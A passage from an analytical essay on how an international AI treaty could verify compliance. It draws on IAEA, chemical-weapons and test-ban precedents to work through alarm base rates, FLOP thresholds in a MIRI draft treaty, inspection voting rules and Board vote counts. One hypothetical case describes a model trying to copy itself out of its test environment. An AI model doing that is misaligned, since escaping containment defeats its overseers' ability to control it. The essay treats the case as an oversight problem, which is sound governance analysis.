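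Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. A year later, the Board repeated in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that the agency could not rule out diversion. By then the doubt extended to declared enriched uranium that inspectors had been unable to check since the attacks. In September 2026, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with the investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister objected that the attackers had disrupted verification and then used that as a pretext, according to Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*.

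His objection has some force for the declared uranium, because a state should not have to answer for doubt that another state's bombing caused. It is much weaker against the 2025 finding, which rested on Iran's conduct before the attacks. It also weakens the longer Iran refuses access, which it wants to make part of a wider settlement. The model agreement already requires the state and the agency to promptly arrange another way to do the work when a site is temporarily unsafe to enter. An AI equivalent of paragraph 19 would need a similar provision, because a fire or a foreign cyberattack could destroy a data centre's records through no fault of the operator.

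### Why an alarm is not a finding

The balance of probabilities may sound like a low standard, but a single alarm can fall far short of it even when the detector is good. Suppose a treaty covers 500 data centres, and exactly one of them is secretly running a forbidden training run. An automatic check raises an alarm at a violating site 95 per cent of the time and at an innocent site 2 per cent of the time. The expected number of alarms is

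$$1 \times 0.95 + 499 \times 0.02 = 0.95 + 9.98 \approx 10.9$$

Only 0.95 of those 10.9 expected alarms, about 9 per cent, comes from the violator. A council that treated each alarm as a finding would find against roughly ten innocent operators for every guilty one.

The council needs to know how likely an alarm is to come from a violator. That depends on how common violations are, as well as on the 95 per cent chance that a violator sets off the alarm. If 25 of the 500 sites were cheating, about 71 per cent of alarms would come from violators. Nobody knows the number of violators in advance, so any claim about what an alarm proves relies on a guess about how many there are.

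A second check helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that whatever caused a false alarm on the first check doesn't make another more likely on the second. Suppose the staff run further checks with the same error rates, only on sites that have failed every earlier check.

| Checks failed | Innocent sites still under suspicion | Chance that the violator is still under suspicion | Chance that a suspected site is the violator |
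|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 95% | 9% |
| Two | 0.2 | 90% | 82% |
| Three | 0.004 | 86% | 99.5% |

Two failed checks easily meet the balance of probabilities standard, and three come close to certainty. But each extra check gives a violator another chance to pass, so with three checks the staff have a 14 per cent chance of clearing a guilty site. A sensible council would therefore require different amounts of proof at different steps. One failed check is enough to justify a question or perhaps a visit, since the burden on an innocent operator is modest, but a finding should require at least two.

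Independence is harder to achieve than the table suggests. A failing cooling plant could make an innocent site fail both an electricity-meter check and a satellite heat-image check. If half of the innocent sites that failed the first check also failed the second, two failures would mean only a 15 per cent chance of guilt. Two instruments that measure much the same thing should count as little more than one. Evidence of a violation from an inspector's visit or an employee's testimony would add more, because a faulty cooling plant couldn't explain it.

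### A number or a judgement

These percentages apply only if everyone knows what a violation is. A treaty could define one as exceeding a measurable limit on computation or as conducting a training run judged "unsafe".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty with measurable limits. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, which is further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Like existing laws, the draft uses computation as a stand-in for capability, though its drafters would have preferred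 to limit capability directly.

Two hostile governments can agree that a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations exceeds the limit without agreeing on whether the resulting model is dangerous, but they still need rules for counting operations. A developer that trained with 8-bit arithmetic, which chips perform faster than 16-bit, could halve its reported total by converting it into 16-bit operations. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many trial answers before the software adjusts its parameters. Producing those answers can take up much of the total, but the draft's definition of a training run does not settle whether that computation counts.

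A numerical limit can still lead to accusations. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration used seismic readings to accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the main Soviet test site transmits shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than a Nevada explosion of the same size. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site, and in 1990 they agreed on rules for on-site measurement. Better instruments could largely settle the dispute because both sides had already agreed on the limit.

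The word "unsafe" covers small but dangerous runs that a FLOP limit misses, and leaves out harmless large ones. But no measurement could settle whether a run is unsafe. The staff would have to show what a model might do, how likely that is and how much risk is too much, and expertise alone can't answer the last question. The accused developer would often know the model best. The Board's treatment of South Korea and Egypt gives some idea of how governments use an undefined term.

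### Presuming the aim

A FLOP count does not show what a developer was trying to build, so the MIRI draft uses a presumption. Under Article II, if a developer exceeds the treaty's limits without explicit authorisation from the technical body, the parties must assume that it aims to create superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly prove such an aim, especially from a half-trained model. With the presumption, they need to prove only that the run was too large and unauthorised.

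Article XII lets any party take "protective actions" on "credible evidence" that someone is breaking the agreement in order to develop superintelligence. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing a data centre. Anyone conducting an oversized, unauthorised run is presumed to be trying to develop superintelligence, so credible evidence of the run would be enough, although the action must also be necessary and proportionate.

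Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and on that premise it would be reckless to wait for proof of intent. An honest developer can also ask for an exemption in advance, for instance for medical technology. But the presumption will sometimes be false, and everyone may know it. A company that trains an oversized weather model without permission has broken the treaty but has not tried to build a superintelligence, and the draft does not say that the company may rebut the presumption. Carlson's approach to undeclared nuclear material would be fairer, because it shifts the burden of proof to the state but allows the state to meet it. Giving the state time to make its case would do little harm if the run stopped in the meantime, and the draft already requires a party that discovers an oversized run to halt it.

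The draft requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" for a protective action, but sets no standard of proof for the council's finding of a violation. The International Criminal Court requires more proof as the consequences become more serious. The draft uses almost the same wording for an inspection as for a protective action, which could be an air strike. An alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being true might meet both standards.

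### Hard cases

Suppose inspectors approve a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and a faulty script repeats some of the training data, taking the total to 1.05 × 10²⁴. The run would violate a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even though an extra 5 per cent is unlikely to make a model dangerous. It probably wouldn't violate a ban on "unsafe" runs. The MIRI presumption may or may not apply, since the inspectors authorised the run but not its final size. The Americans and Soviets sensibly agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of their 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests in a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. An AI treaty could borrow that rule, though it would lead to some argument over what counts as slight and unintended.

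Measurement error makes such cases harder. If the staff have to estimate the total from the hardware, they might get 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a standard error of 0.2 × 10²⁴. Assuming normally distributed errors and no other evidence, there is a 69 per cent chance that the run exceeded the limit of 10²⁴. That meets the balance of probabilities, but it leaves almost a one-in-three chance that the operator obeyed the rule. To be 95 per cent sure, the staff would need an estimate of about 1.33 × 10²⁴. A stricter standard of proof therefore works like a higher limit, and a developer who knows the staff's margin of error can train up to that higher limit.

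A refused visit is weaker evidence of a violation than it looks. Suppose nine in ten violators would refuse inspectors, and three in ten innocent operators would also refuse, to protect trade secrets. In the example of the 500 data centres, a refusal after one alarm would then raise the chance of guilt from 9 per cent to only about 22 per cent. The MIRI presumption would not help, because it applies only once someone has shown that the run broke the limits.

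Carlson would treat the refusal as a violation in itself. If a state prevents the agency from doing its work and makes no good-faith effort to find an alternative, he considers this enough for a finding of non-compliance, whether or not the state diverted anything. The MIRI draft supports the same approach, because a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call for a challenge inspection. The council could establish a breach by showing that the state missed the deadline. The draft's article on disputes has no equivalent of paragraph 19 to cover an operator who cooperates fully but whose records turn out to be useless.

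Suppose that an approved run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP produces a model that tries to copy itself out of its test environment. The run is within the limit, so there is no violation to find. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours. "Worrisome" is as vague as "unsafe", but a pause is not an accusation, so the staff can reasonably order one on weaker evidence than a finding requires. If the operator ignores the order, the violation is easy to prove. But each member of the council, initially the United States and China, can veto the technical body's decisions, including a pause on its own territory. Runs below 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can complete in about a week at full speed, need no approval or monitoring, so inspectors would probably never see the behaviour in those runs.

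## The vote that opens an inspection

An inspection needs less proof than a finding, because a needless inspection only takes up some of an innocent operator's working days and perhaps exposes some trade secrets. Refusing an inspection can be a worse mistake, because the evidence may disappear before anyone asks again. It therefore makes sense to decide on inspections separately from referrals.

Let *p* be the chance that a site is in violation, *c* the cost of inspecting an innocent site and *L* the harm from leaving a violator alone. If an inspection would stop the violation, it is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

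$$p > \frac{c}{c + L}$$

If a missed violation does twenty times as much harm as a needless visit, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. In the example of the 500 data centres, a single alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being true, so it would justify an inspection. If a false referral does as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. These ratios are guesses, and the harm a visit does depends heavily on what inspectors can see. A visit that exposed a frontier model's parameters to a rival could cost the developer billions.

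### Thirty-one votes to stop, thirty to start

Under a red-light rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, whereas a green-light rule requires the council to vote for the inspection before it can go ahead.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a red-light rule, meaning an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Under *Article IX*, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The request goes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, and preparations start once the Director-General has checked that it is complete. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires a vote of three quarters of all its members. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, so thin evidence alone is not a ground for voting against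 an inspection.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a green-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it. *Article IV*, the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on the treaty's verification rules, explains the timetable. The Director-General informs the suspected state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which the state must give within 72 hours. The Council decides within 96 hours of receiving the inspection request. If the Council approves, the inspectors must reach the country within six days of the original request.

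| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | 41 | 51 |
| Deciding vote | 31 against, to stop the inspection | 30 in favour, to open it |
| Deadline | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Possible voters if accuser and suspect both have seats | 39 | 49 |
| Who can frustrate that vote by abstaining | 9 members, and the inspection goes ahead | 20 members, and there is no inspection |
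| Who has to persuade the council | The suspect | The accuser |

Three quarters of 41 is 30.75, so 31 votes are needed. The chemical treaty excludes the accuser and the suspect from the decision. The test-ban treaty allows both to join the discussion "without voting". The American commentary explains this phrase as giving states without a council seat the right to take part, but the wording appears to cover council members too, which would leave 49 voters.

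If the United States accused another member of the chemical council of making nerve agent, the accused state would need 31 of the other 39 governments to vote within half a day to block an inspection. Western states hold ten of the council's seats, so the nine besides the United States could let the inspection go ahead by not voting. On the test-ban council, North America and Western Europe have ten seats and Eastern Europe has seven. If the United States accused a state from another region and the other 16 members of those two groups supported it, it would still need 14 more votes from Africa, Asia and Latin America within four days to open an inspection.

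Abstentions help the accuser under a red-light rule and the suspect under a green-light rule. If 15 governments support an inspection, 15 oppose it and the rest abstain, the chemical inspection goes ahead and the nuclear one does not. The choice of rule would matter for AI because many governments on a large council would want to avoid offending either the United States or China.

The test-ban treaty becomes more favourable to inspectors once they are on site. They send the council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to end it. But drilling for radioactive samples needs 26 votes in favour, and so does extending the inspection by up to 70 days beyond the first 60. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping, 34 members must vote to make them continue.

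### Why the negotiators chose different rules

In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice chemical weapons inspections that no state could refuse. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials then became more worried about inspectors visiting their own secret sites. The final treaty kept a strong right to inspect but let states protect secrets during the visit.

The test-ban negotiators had the same argument a few years later. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) records that the United States and most Western governments wanted a red-light rule, because seeking the council's approval would cause politicking and delay while evidence disappeared. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can leak from an underground explosion, loses half its activity in about five days. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel were more concerned about harassment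 and spying on military sites, and wanted to require approval by two thirds or three quarters of the council.

Australia proposed that the vote depend on the evidence. A request based on the treaty's own monitoring stations would go ahead unless two thirds of the council opposed it (a red-light rule), while a request based only on a state's satellites or other national intelligence would need two thirds in favour (a green-light rule). The proposal was sensible because every member could examine the stations' data, but only a few could check another government's intelligence. An AI treaty could copy it by applying the red-light rule to an alarm from a sealed electricity meter and the green-light rule to a secret tip.

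The negotiators bargained over a single number, the votes needed to open an inspection. The chair's drafts of May and June 1996 required a simple majority, or 26 of 51. China objected that opening an inspection was a matter of substance and should need two thirds, or 34. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three fifths, or 31. In August, after China made clear that it would not sign otherwise, the United States agreed to 30, halfway between 26 and 34. According to the Acronym Institute, this was the only substantive change to the June draft.

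China, India and Pakistan had all signed the chemical treaty in 1993, so they could accept a red-light rule in some circumstances. But a nuclear test-ban inspection is much more intrusive. It can cover 1,000 square kilometres and last 130 days, while a chemical challenge inspection normally lasts no more than 84 hours. A red-light rule is also less necessary for the test ban, because a planned network of 321 stations can give the council data on a suspected explosion, while no comparable network can detect a factory making nerve agent. These differences make the green-light rule easier to defend, but the 30-vote threshold came from China's bargaining power rather than a calculation of risk.

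AI resembles chemical weapons more than nuclear tests because a training run makes no seismic signal and its computers may look the same as those answering customers' queries. But an AI inspection could expose military work, which would give China and the United States the same reason for caution that China had in 1996.

### Managed access and penalties for abuse

Managed access means the inspected state can limit what inspectors see, provided it still helps them answer the question they came to answer. The annex to the chemical treaty lets a state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state can also restrict chemical analysis to checking for relevant substances, and let inspectors enter only some rooms, which they choose at random. Under the test-ban treaty, a state that restricts access must try to demonstrate compliance by other means, and it may not use the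 restrictions to hide a violation. It also has 48 hours to comment on the draft report and identify information it thinks the inspectors should not circulate.

The United States had a legal concern as well as a military one, because its constitution restricts searches of private property. The test-ban treaty allows for such limits, so a court could delay access to a company's site without putting the government in breach. The government would still have to offer alternatives.

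Covering a computer hardly hinders a search for nerve agent, but it could hide most of the evidence of a training run. Covering computers would matter less if inspectors only had to find undeclared chips, one of the tasks for which Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections. Checking what declared chips are doing is harder, because the treaty would have to guarantee access to some measurements, such as traffic between the chips, while still protecting the model's parameters and customers' data.

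Random access could work fairly well for a large run. In the earlier example, a third of the data centre's power was unexplained. If the hidden run occupied four of twelve equal halls and inspectors chose five at random, the chance of missing all four would be

$$\binom{8}{5} \Big/ \binom{12}{5} = \frac{56}{792} \approx 7\%$$

So the inspectors would have a 93 per cent chance of entering at least one of the right halls. But they would have to recognise the run, and the operator could pause it or move it to another hall. The inspectors would need to choose the halls and preserve the machines' records before the operator could respond.

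The chemical treaty gives a state up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the requested perimeter. Even if they arrive 12 hours after the state receives notice, the earliest possible time, the state can keep them out until five days after the notice. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, which helps them find barrels but would not stop someone from deleting files or sending them over a network. The 12-hour limit on the council's vote would be of little use to an AI inspectorate if the operator then had several days to prepare.

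Both treaties also discourage malicious requests. Under the test-ban treaty, if the council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend that state's right to request inspections or sit on the council. The chemical council reviews every challenge inspection for abuse and may consider charging the accuser. An honest mistake is not abuse, but a government with few allies may worry that the council would treat it as such.

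### Why nobody uses the chemical red-light rule

The public record shows no request for a challenge inspection since the chemical treaty came into force in April 1997. After the April 2018 gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory". According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), member states asked the Secretariat in 2003 to maintain a high standard of readiness and report any problems, and that request still stands.

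Deterrence does not seem to be the main reason for the lack of requests. It may have had some effect, since a government that expects inspectors at short notice may decide not to make chemical weapons, but nobody can count the programmes that never began. If deterrence were the main reason, there should also be few serious accusations, yet the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's first five years without requesting an inspection. The threat of a challenge inspection also failed to persuade Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria to declare all its chemical weapons. Inspectors and the new authorities have discovered large undeclared quantities there since he fell in December 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

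Sudan is a more recent test. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned the commander of Sudan's army over alleged chemical weapons use but published no evidence, as Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* recounts. The United States formally accused Sudan's government in April, and Sudan complained that Washington had bypassed the OPCW. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* reports further sanctions in June. In October, Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) called for an OPCW investigation, including a challenge inspection.

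By July 2026 the United States was saying that Sudan's own investigating committee was no substitute for an independent OPCW inspection (Sudan Tribune, 2026). Any member could request an inspection, as The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) pointed out in September. The United States would not have needed any votes in its favour. But in November Britain was still asking Sudan to complete a national investigation, in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

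Political risk explains this behaviour better than deterrence does. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may reveal an intelligence source. The suspect may retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's own sites. The visit may also find nothing. Suppose an accuser is 80 per cent sure of a violation, and inspectors would find proof of a real violation half the time. They then have a 60 per cent chance of finding no proof. If they find none, the chance of guilt is still two thirds (0.4/0.6), but the suspect can present the result as an acquittal. Sanctions under national law avoid that risk.

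The war in Sudan may also prevent inspectors from working safely. The OPCW is short of money too, largely because of unpaid American dues. Greg Koblentz, an American chemical weapons expert quoted by The Straits Times, said that the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution for 2026 by October. He expected the shortfall to prevent new investigations, including one in Sudan.

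New START offers some evidence that states request inspections more readily when a request is not an accusation. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections of declared sites a year without giving a reason, and the two sides made 328 in total. An AI treaty could give each party a similar yearly quota of visits that require no allegation. The treaty would still need challenge inspections for undeclared sites, but inspectors and operators would already be used to short-notice visits.

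No one has ever applied the nuclear green-light rule, because the treaty is not in force. All 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first, and nine ratifications were still missing after Russia withdrew its own in 2023, including those of the United States and China. The treaty's preparatory commission has rehearsed inspections, notably in Jordan in 2014, but diplomats have never cast a binding vote on whether to inspect a real suspect. North Korea's six nuclear tests could not have led to such a vote, since North Korea has not signed the treaty.

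### Special inspections and North Korea

The IAEA can request a special inspection without a vote, but it needs the state's agreement to enter. Under the model safeguards agreement, it may ask for one when its information, including the state's explanations, is not enough for it to do its work. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without delay. In 1992 the agency carried out a special inspection in Romania at the invitation of a new government that wanted to clear up its predecessor's secret nuclear work.

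North Korea was less willing. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors checked this by measuring americium in their samples. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and separation removes the americium already formed. The amount in a sample therefore shows roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. The results pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. American satellite photographs also showed two apparent nuclear waste sites that North Korea had not declared, where samples might have revealed how much plutonium it had made.

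Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, requested a special inspection of the two sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. On 25 February the Board, whose members had seen the photographs, gave North Korea a month to admit the inspectors. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

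The Board took 51 days from Blix's request to the referral, compared with almost 27 months in Iran's case. North Korea's refusal made the decision easier, because a refusal needs little proof. But even 51 days would be too long to stop a six-week training run. The inspectors also never got into the sites. In October 1994 the United States agreed to a deal that let North Korea postpone the disputed inspections until work on two promised power reactors was well advanced. Inspectors still had no samples from the waste sites when North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The agency has not formally demanded a special inspection of an unwilling state since the North Korean case, and it did not do so with Syria in 2008.

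## The vote that sends a case onward

The IAEA's Board of Governors reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026. Of its 35 members, 23 voted in favour, three voted against, eight abstained and one did not vote. The resolution passed because it needed only more votes in favour than against. If it had needed two thirds of all members, or 24 votes, it would have failed by one vote.

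Whether a case is referred can depend on how abstentions count and whether the accused may vote, as well as on the number of votes needed.

### Six voting rules

The Board decides by a majority of those voting. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, only a yes or a no counts as a vote, and a tie defeats the proposal. Two thirds of the governors must be present, but they need not vote. In principle, the Board could report a state to the Security Council by one vote to none if every other governor abstained. Decisions on the Board's budget and the appointment of the Director General require two thirds of those voting. A simple majority of governors could extend that requirement to referrals.

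On a board of 35, a majority of all members is 18 votes, however many governors abstain or stay away. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. This rule suits decisions made without a meeting, when nobody is "present". According to a United Nations legal opinion, the General Assembly's members need such a majority to move a session away from headquarters if they decide outside the Assembly.

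Requiring two thirds of all members is stricter still. The OPCW's Executive Council uses this rule for matters of substance, so it needs 28 votes out of 41. In July 2020 the Council condemned Syria's chemical attacks on Ltamenah by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. If two of the 29 had abstained, the decision would have failed despite a vote of 27 to 3 in favour.

Under consensus, a decision passes if nobody present objects, so a government with doubts can stay silent and let it through without endorsing it. Unanimity is stricter, at least where every member has to vote yes. Consensus still lets the accused block a decision by objecting, as either side could in New START's joint commission.

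If a decision requires consensus among all members except the accused, the accused cannot veto it. The members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted this rule in January 1992 for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of their commitments, and used it to suspend Yugoslavia that year. But a single ally of the accused can still block the decision, as Belarus could have done if other members had tried to suspend Russia this way after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

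Under the last rule, a decision passes unless enough members object, which applies the red-light rule to findings and penalties instead of inspections. At the World Trade Organization, members adopt a panel's ruling on a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it. The winning state would have to agree too, so adoption is practically automatic. Rejection is easier in the European Union. Under a 2011 regulation, the European Commission can recommend a fine for a euro-area state that runs an excessive deficit, and the fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro-area states rejects it within ten days. A qualified majority is roughly 55 per cent of the voting states with 65 per cent of their population.

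Reversing the default has moved political pressure to other parts of these systems. In July 2016 the Commission itself recommended that Spain and Portugal pay nothing. From December 2019, a state that lost a trade case could appeal to a body that could no longer hear appeals, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

| Rule | Result on a council of 35 | Effect of an abstention | Effect of the accused's own "no" |
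|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting | Passes with more yes than no votes | None | Cancels one yes |
| Majority of all members | Passes with 18 yes votes | Same as a no | Same as an abstention |
| Two thirds of all members | Passes with 24 yes votes | Same as a no | Same as an abstention |
| Consensus | Passes if nobody objects | Lets the decision pass | Blocks it |
| Consensus without the accused | Passes if nobody else objects | Lets the decision pass | None |
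| Adoption unless a majority of all members objects | Fails with 18 objections | Helps the decision pass | One of the 18, unless the rules exclude it |

### Five votes in Vienna

The Board usually meets in private, and the agency does not officially publish how its members voted, as Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* noted in 2011. Most counts therefore come from diplomats who were in the room. The five counts below each add up to 35.

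| Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | With 18 votes needed | With 24 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, September 2005: finding | 22 | 1 | 12 | 0 | Passes | Fails by 2 |
| Iran, February 2006: referral | 27 | 3 | 5 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Syria, June 2011: finding and referral | 17 | 6 | 11 | 1 | Fails by 1 | Fails by 7 |
| Iran, June 2025: finding | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | Passes | Fails by 5 |
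| Iran, September 2026: referral | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | Passes | Fails by 1 |

All five passed under the Board's own rule and would also have passed under a rule requiring two thirds of those voting. They would all have failed under consensus, even if the accused's vote were not counted. None would have failed under a rule requiring 18 objections to block them, because none drew more than six.

The 2011 vote on Syria was the closest. The resolution found that Syria had secretly built a reactor at Dair al Zour, which Israel had bombed in 2007. Seventeen of the board's 35 members voted in favor and six voted against. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, described the margin as nearly three to one, while Crail, in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, wrote that roughly half the board had approved. A yes vote from Mongolia, which was absent, would have made a majority of all members. Iran's envoy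 accused the agency of a "legitimacy crisis" the next day, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Iran condemns IAEA move against Syria*.

The 11 states that abstained did so for different reasons. Diplomats told Crail that the staff's conclusion that the building was "very likely" a reactor was too weak to support a referral, and one added that Israel had already destroyed any threat. Hibbs reports that the agency had told these states its experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers had added the "very likely". He also reports that ambassadors from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, thought most of the abstentions expressed a lack of confidence in the Director General and in safeguards. Under the Board's rule, abstentions are not counted, whatever the reason for them, but if a referral required a majority of all members, each abstention would have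 the same effect as a vote against referring Syria.

These counterfactuals show how narrow a vote was, but not what would have happened under another rule, because governments vote with the rule in mind. In September 2026 the sponsors did not need a 24th vote, and an abstaining government knew that its abstention would not change the outcome. With a higher threshold, the sponsors would have lobbied harder, and so would Iran, Russia and China.

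### How the Board's members changed their votes

Iran's case shows that waiting can win votes. Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and *IAEA* (2006) list every government that voted in the first two rounds. Ten of the 35 seats changed hands between September and February. The departing members had cast five yes votes and five abstentions, and their replacements cast five yes votes, three abstentions and two votes against. The rise from 22 to 27 yes votes therefore came entirely from Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had all abstained in September.

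In Iran Watch's *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Resolution on Iran* (2006), Straw called "the scale of the vote" significant and stressed the improvement since September. But who the new supporters were probably mattered more than how many there were, because Russia and China can each veto action by the Security Council. All five permanent members voted for the 2006 referral, and the Council later imposed sanctions. Russia and China voted against the referrals of Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2026. A referral under an AI treaty could win 24 of 35 votes without either the United States or China, but it might then achieve very little.

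The second Iranian case followed a similar course, though fewer important governments changed their votes. *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran* (Liechtenstein and Gambrell, 2025) reported 19 votes for the finding of June 2025. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* reported 19 votes and 12 abstentions on a resolution demanding information from Iran that November, after the Board's annual change of members. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) counted 21 yes votes and 10 abstentions for a further demand in June 2026. The referral that September received 23 yes votes. The same governments held the seats from November to September, so a net four moved from abstaining to voting yes. Part of the change may reflect differences in the resolutions' wording. Iran's refusal to let inspectors back into the bombed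 sites is another likely reason.

### When the accused has a seat

No governor has to stand aside, so a state with a seat can vote on its own case. South Korea is listed among the members who voted in September 2005. Board members take and leave their seats at the General Conference each autumn, so South Korea must also have had a seat in November 2004, when the Board closed its case without a finding. The Board did not vote on that conclusion, and a harsher one would have needed South Korea's agreement to pass by consensus. But Egypt was treated much the same a few months later without a seat, so South Korea's membership is at most part of the explanation.

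Recusal, the practice of making an interested member stand aside, can fail if the number of votes required stays the same. Suppose the accused holds one of 35 seats and a referral needs 24 votes. Barring the accused from voting changes nothing, because not voting has the same effect as voting no. The drafters would also have to remove its seat from the total, which would lower the requirement to 23 out of 34.

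The same problem arises with the member that did not vote in September 2026 because, according to ABC News, it was in arrears. Under the IAEA Statute, a member normally loses its vote once it owes as much as two years' contributions. If "two thirds of all members" meant two thirds of those entitled to vote, the referral of Iran would have needed 23 votes, exactly the number it received. A treaty that uses this rule should therefore specify whether a member without a vote counts toward the total.

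Recusal also misses members who are not yet under suspicion. Syria was one of the three states that voted against referring Iran in February 2006. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria 19 months later, and the Board went on to find that Syria should have declared the reactor before building it. Syria may well have had its own reasons for wanting the Board to be lenient, but nobody had accused it of anything when it voted.

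Excluding the accuser as well, as the chemical treaty does for inspection requests, would guard against a different conflict of interest. The United States was at war with Iran when it co-sponsored the 2026 referral. The result would have been 22 to 3 without its vote, and 19 to 3 without the votes of the four main sponsors. Either way, the referral would still have passed under the Board's rule. If the rule had required 24 votes from a fixed total of 35, excluding supporters would only have made the referral harder to pass.

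### Fifteen members who are usually right

A simple model shows the effect of raising the threshold. Suppose a council has 15 members and each judges a case correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Everyone votes, and a member votes to refer whenever they think the accused is guilty. If a referral needs *k* votes, the chance that the council refers a guilty party is

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{15} \binom{15}{j}\, 0.7^{\,j}\, 0.3^{\,15-j}$$

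Here *j* is the number of members who vote yes. For an innocent party, 0.7 and 0.3 change places, because a yes vote is then a mistake.

| Votes needed | Guilty party referred | Innocent party referred | Guilty party with three allies referred | Innocent party with three enemies referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 5% | 72% | 28% |
| 10 | 72% | 0.4% | 25% | 4% |
| 15 | 0.5% | Almost 0% | 0% | Almost 0% |

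If a referral needs eight of the 15 votes, the council is much more reliable than any of its members. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that this is true of a simple majority as long as each member is right more often than not. Raising the threshold to ten almost eliminates false referrals, but the council then misses more than a quarter of guilty parties. Requiring unanimity would miss nearly all of them, because 15 people who are each wrong 30 per cent of the time are very unlikely to all be right at once.

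The best threshold depends on what share of the accused are guilty when cases reach the council. Suppose 100 cases arrive and ten of the accused are guilty. If referral takes eight votes, the council refers about 9.5 guilty parties and 4.5 innocent ones. If it takes ten, the council refers about 7.2 guilty parties and 0.3 innocent ones. Ten votes looks better unless a missed violation does nearly twice as much harm as a false referral. But if the technical staff filter the cases well and 50 of the 100 are guilty, raising the threshold from eight to ten lets another 11 violators go and spares only about two innocent parties. A council whose technical staff filter cases well can therefore use a lower threshold.

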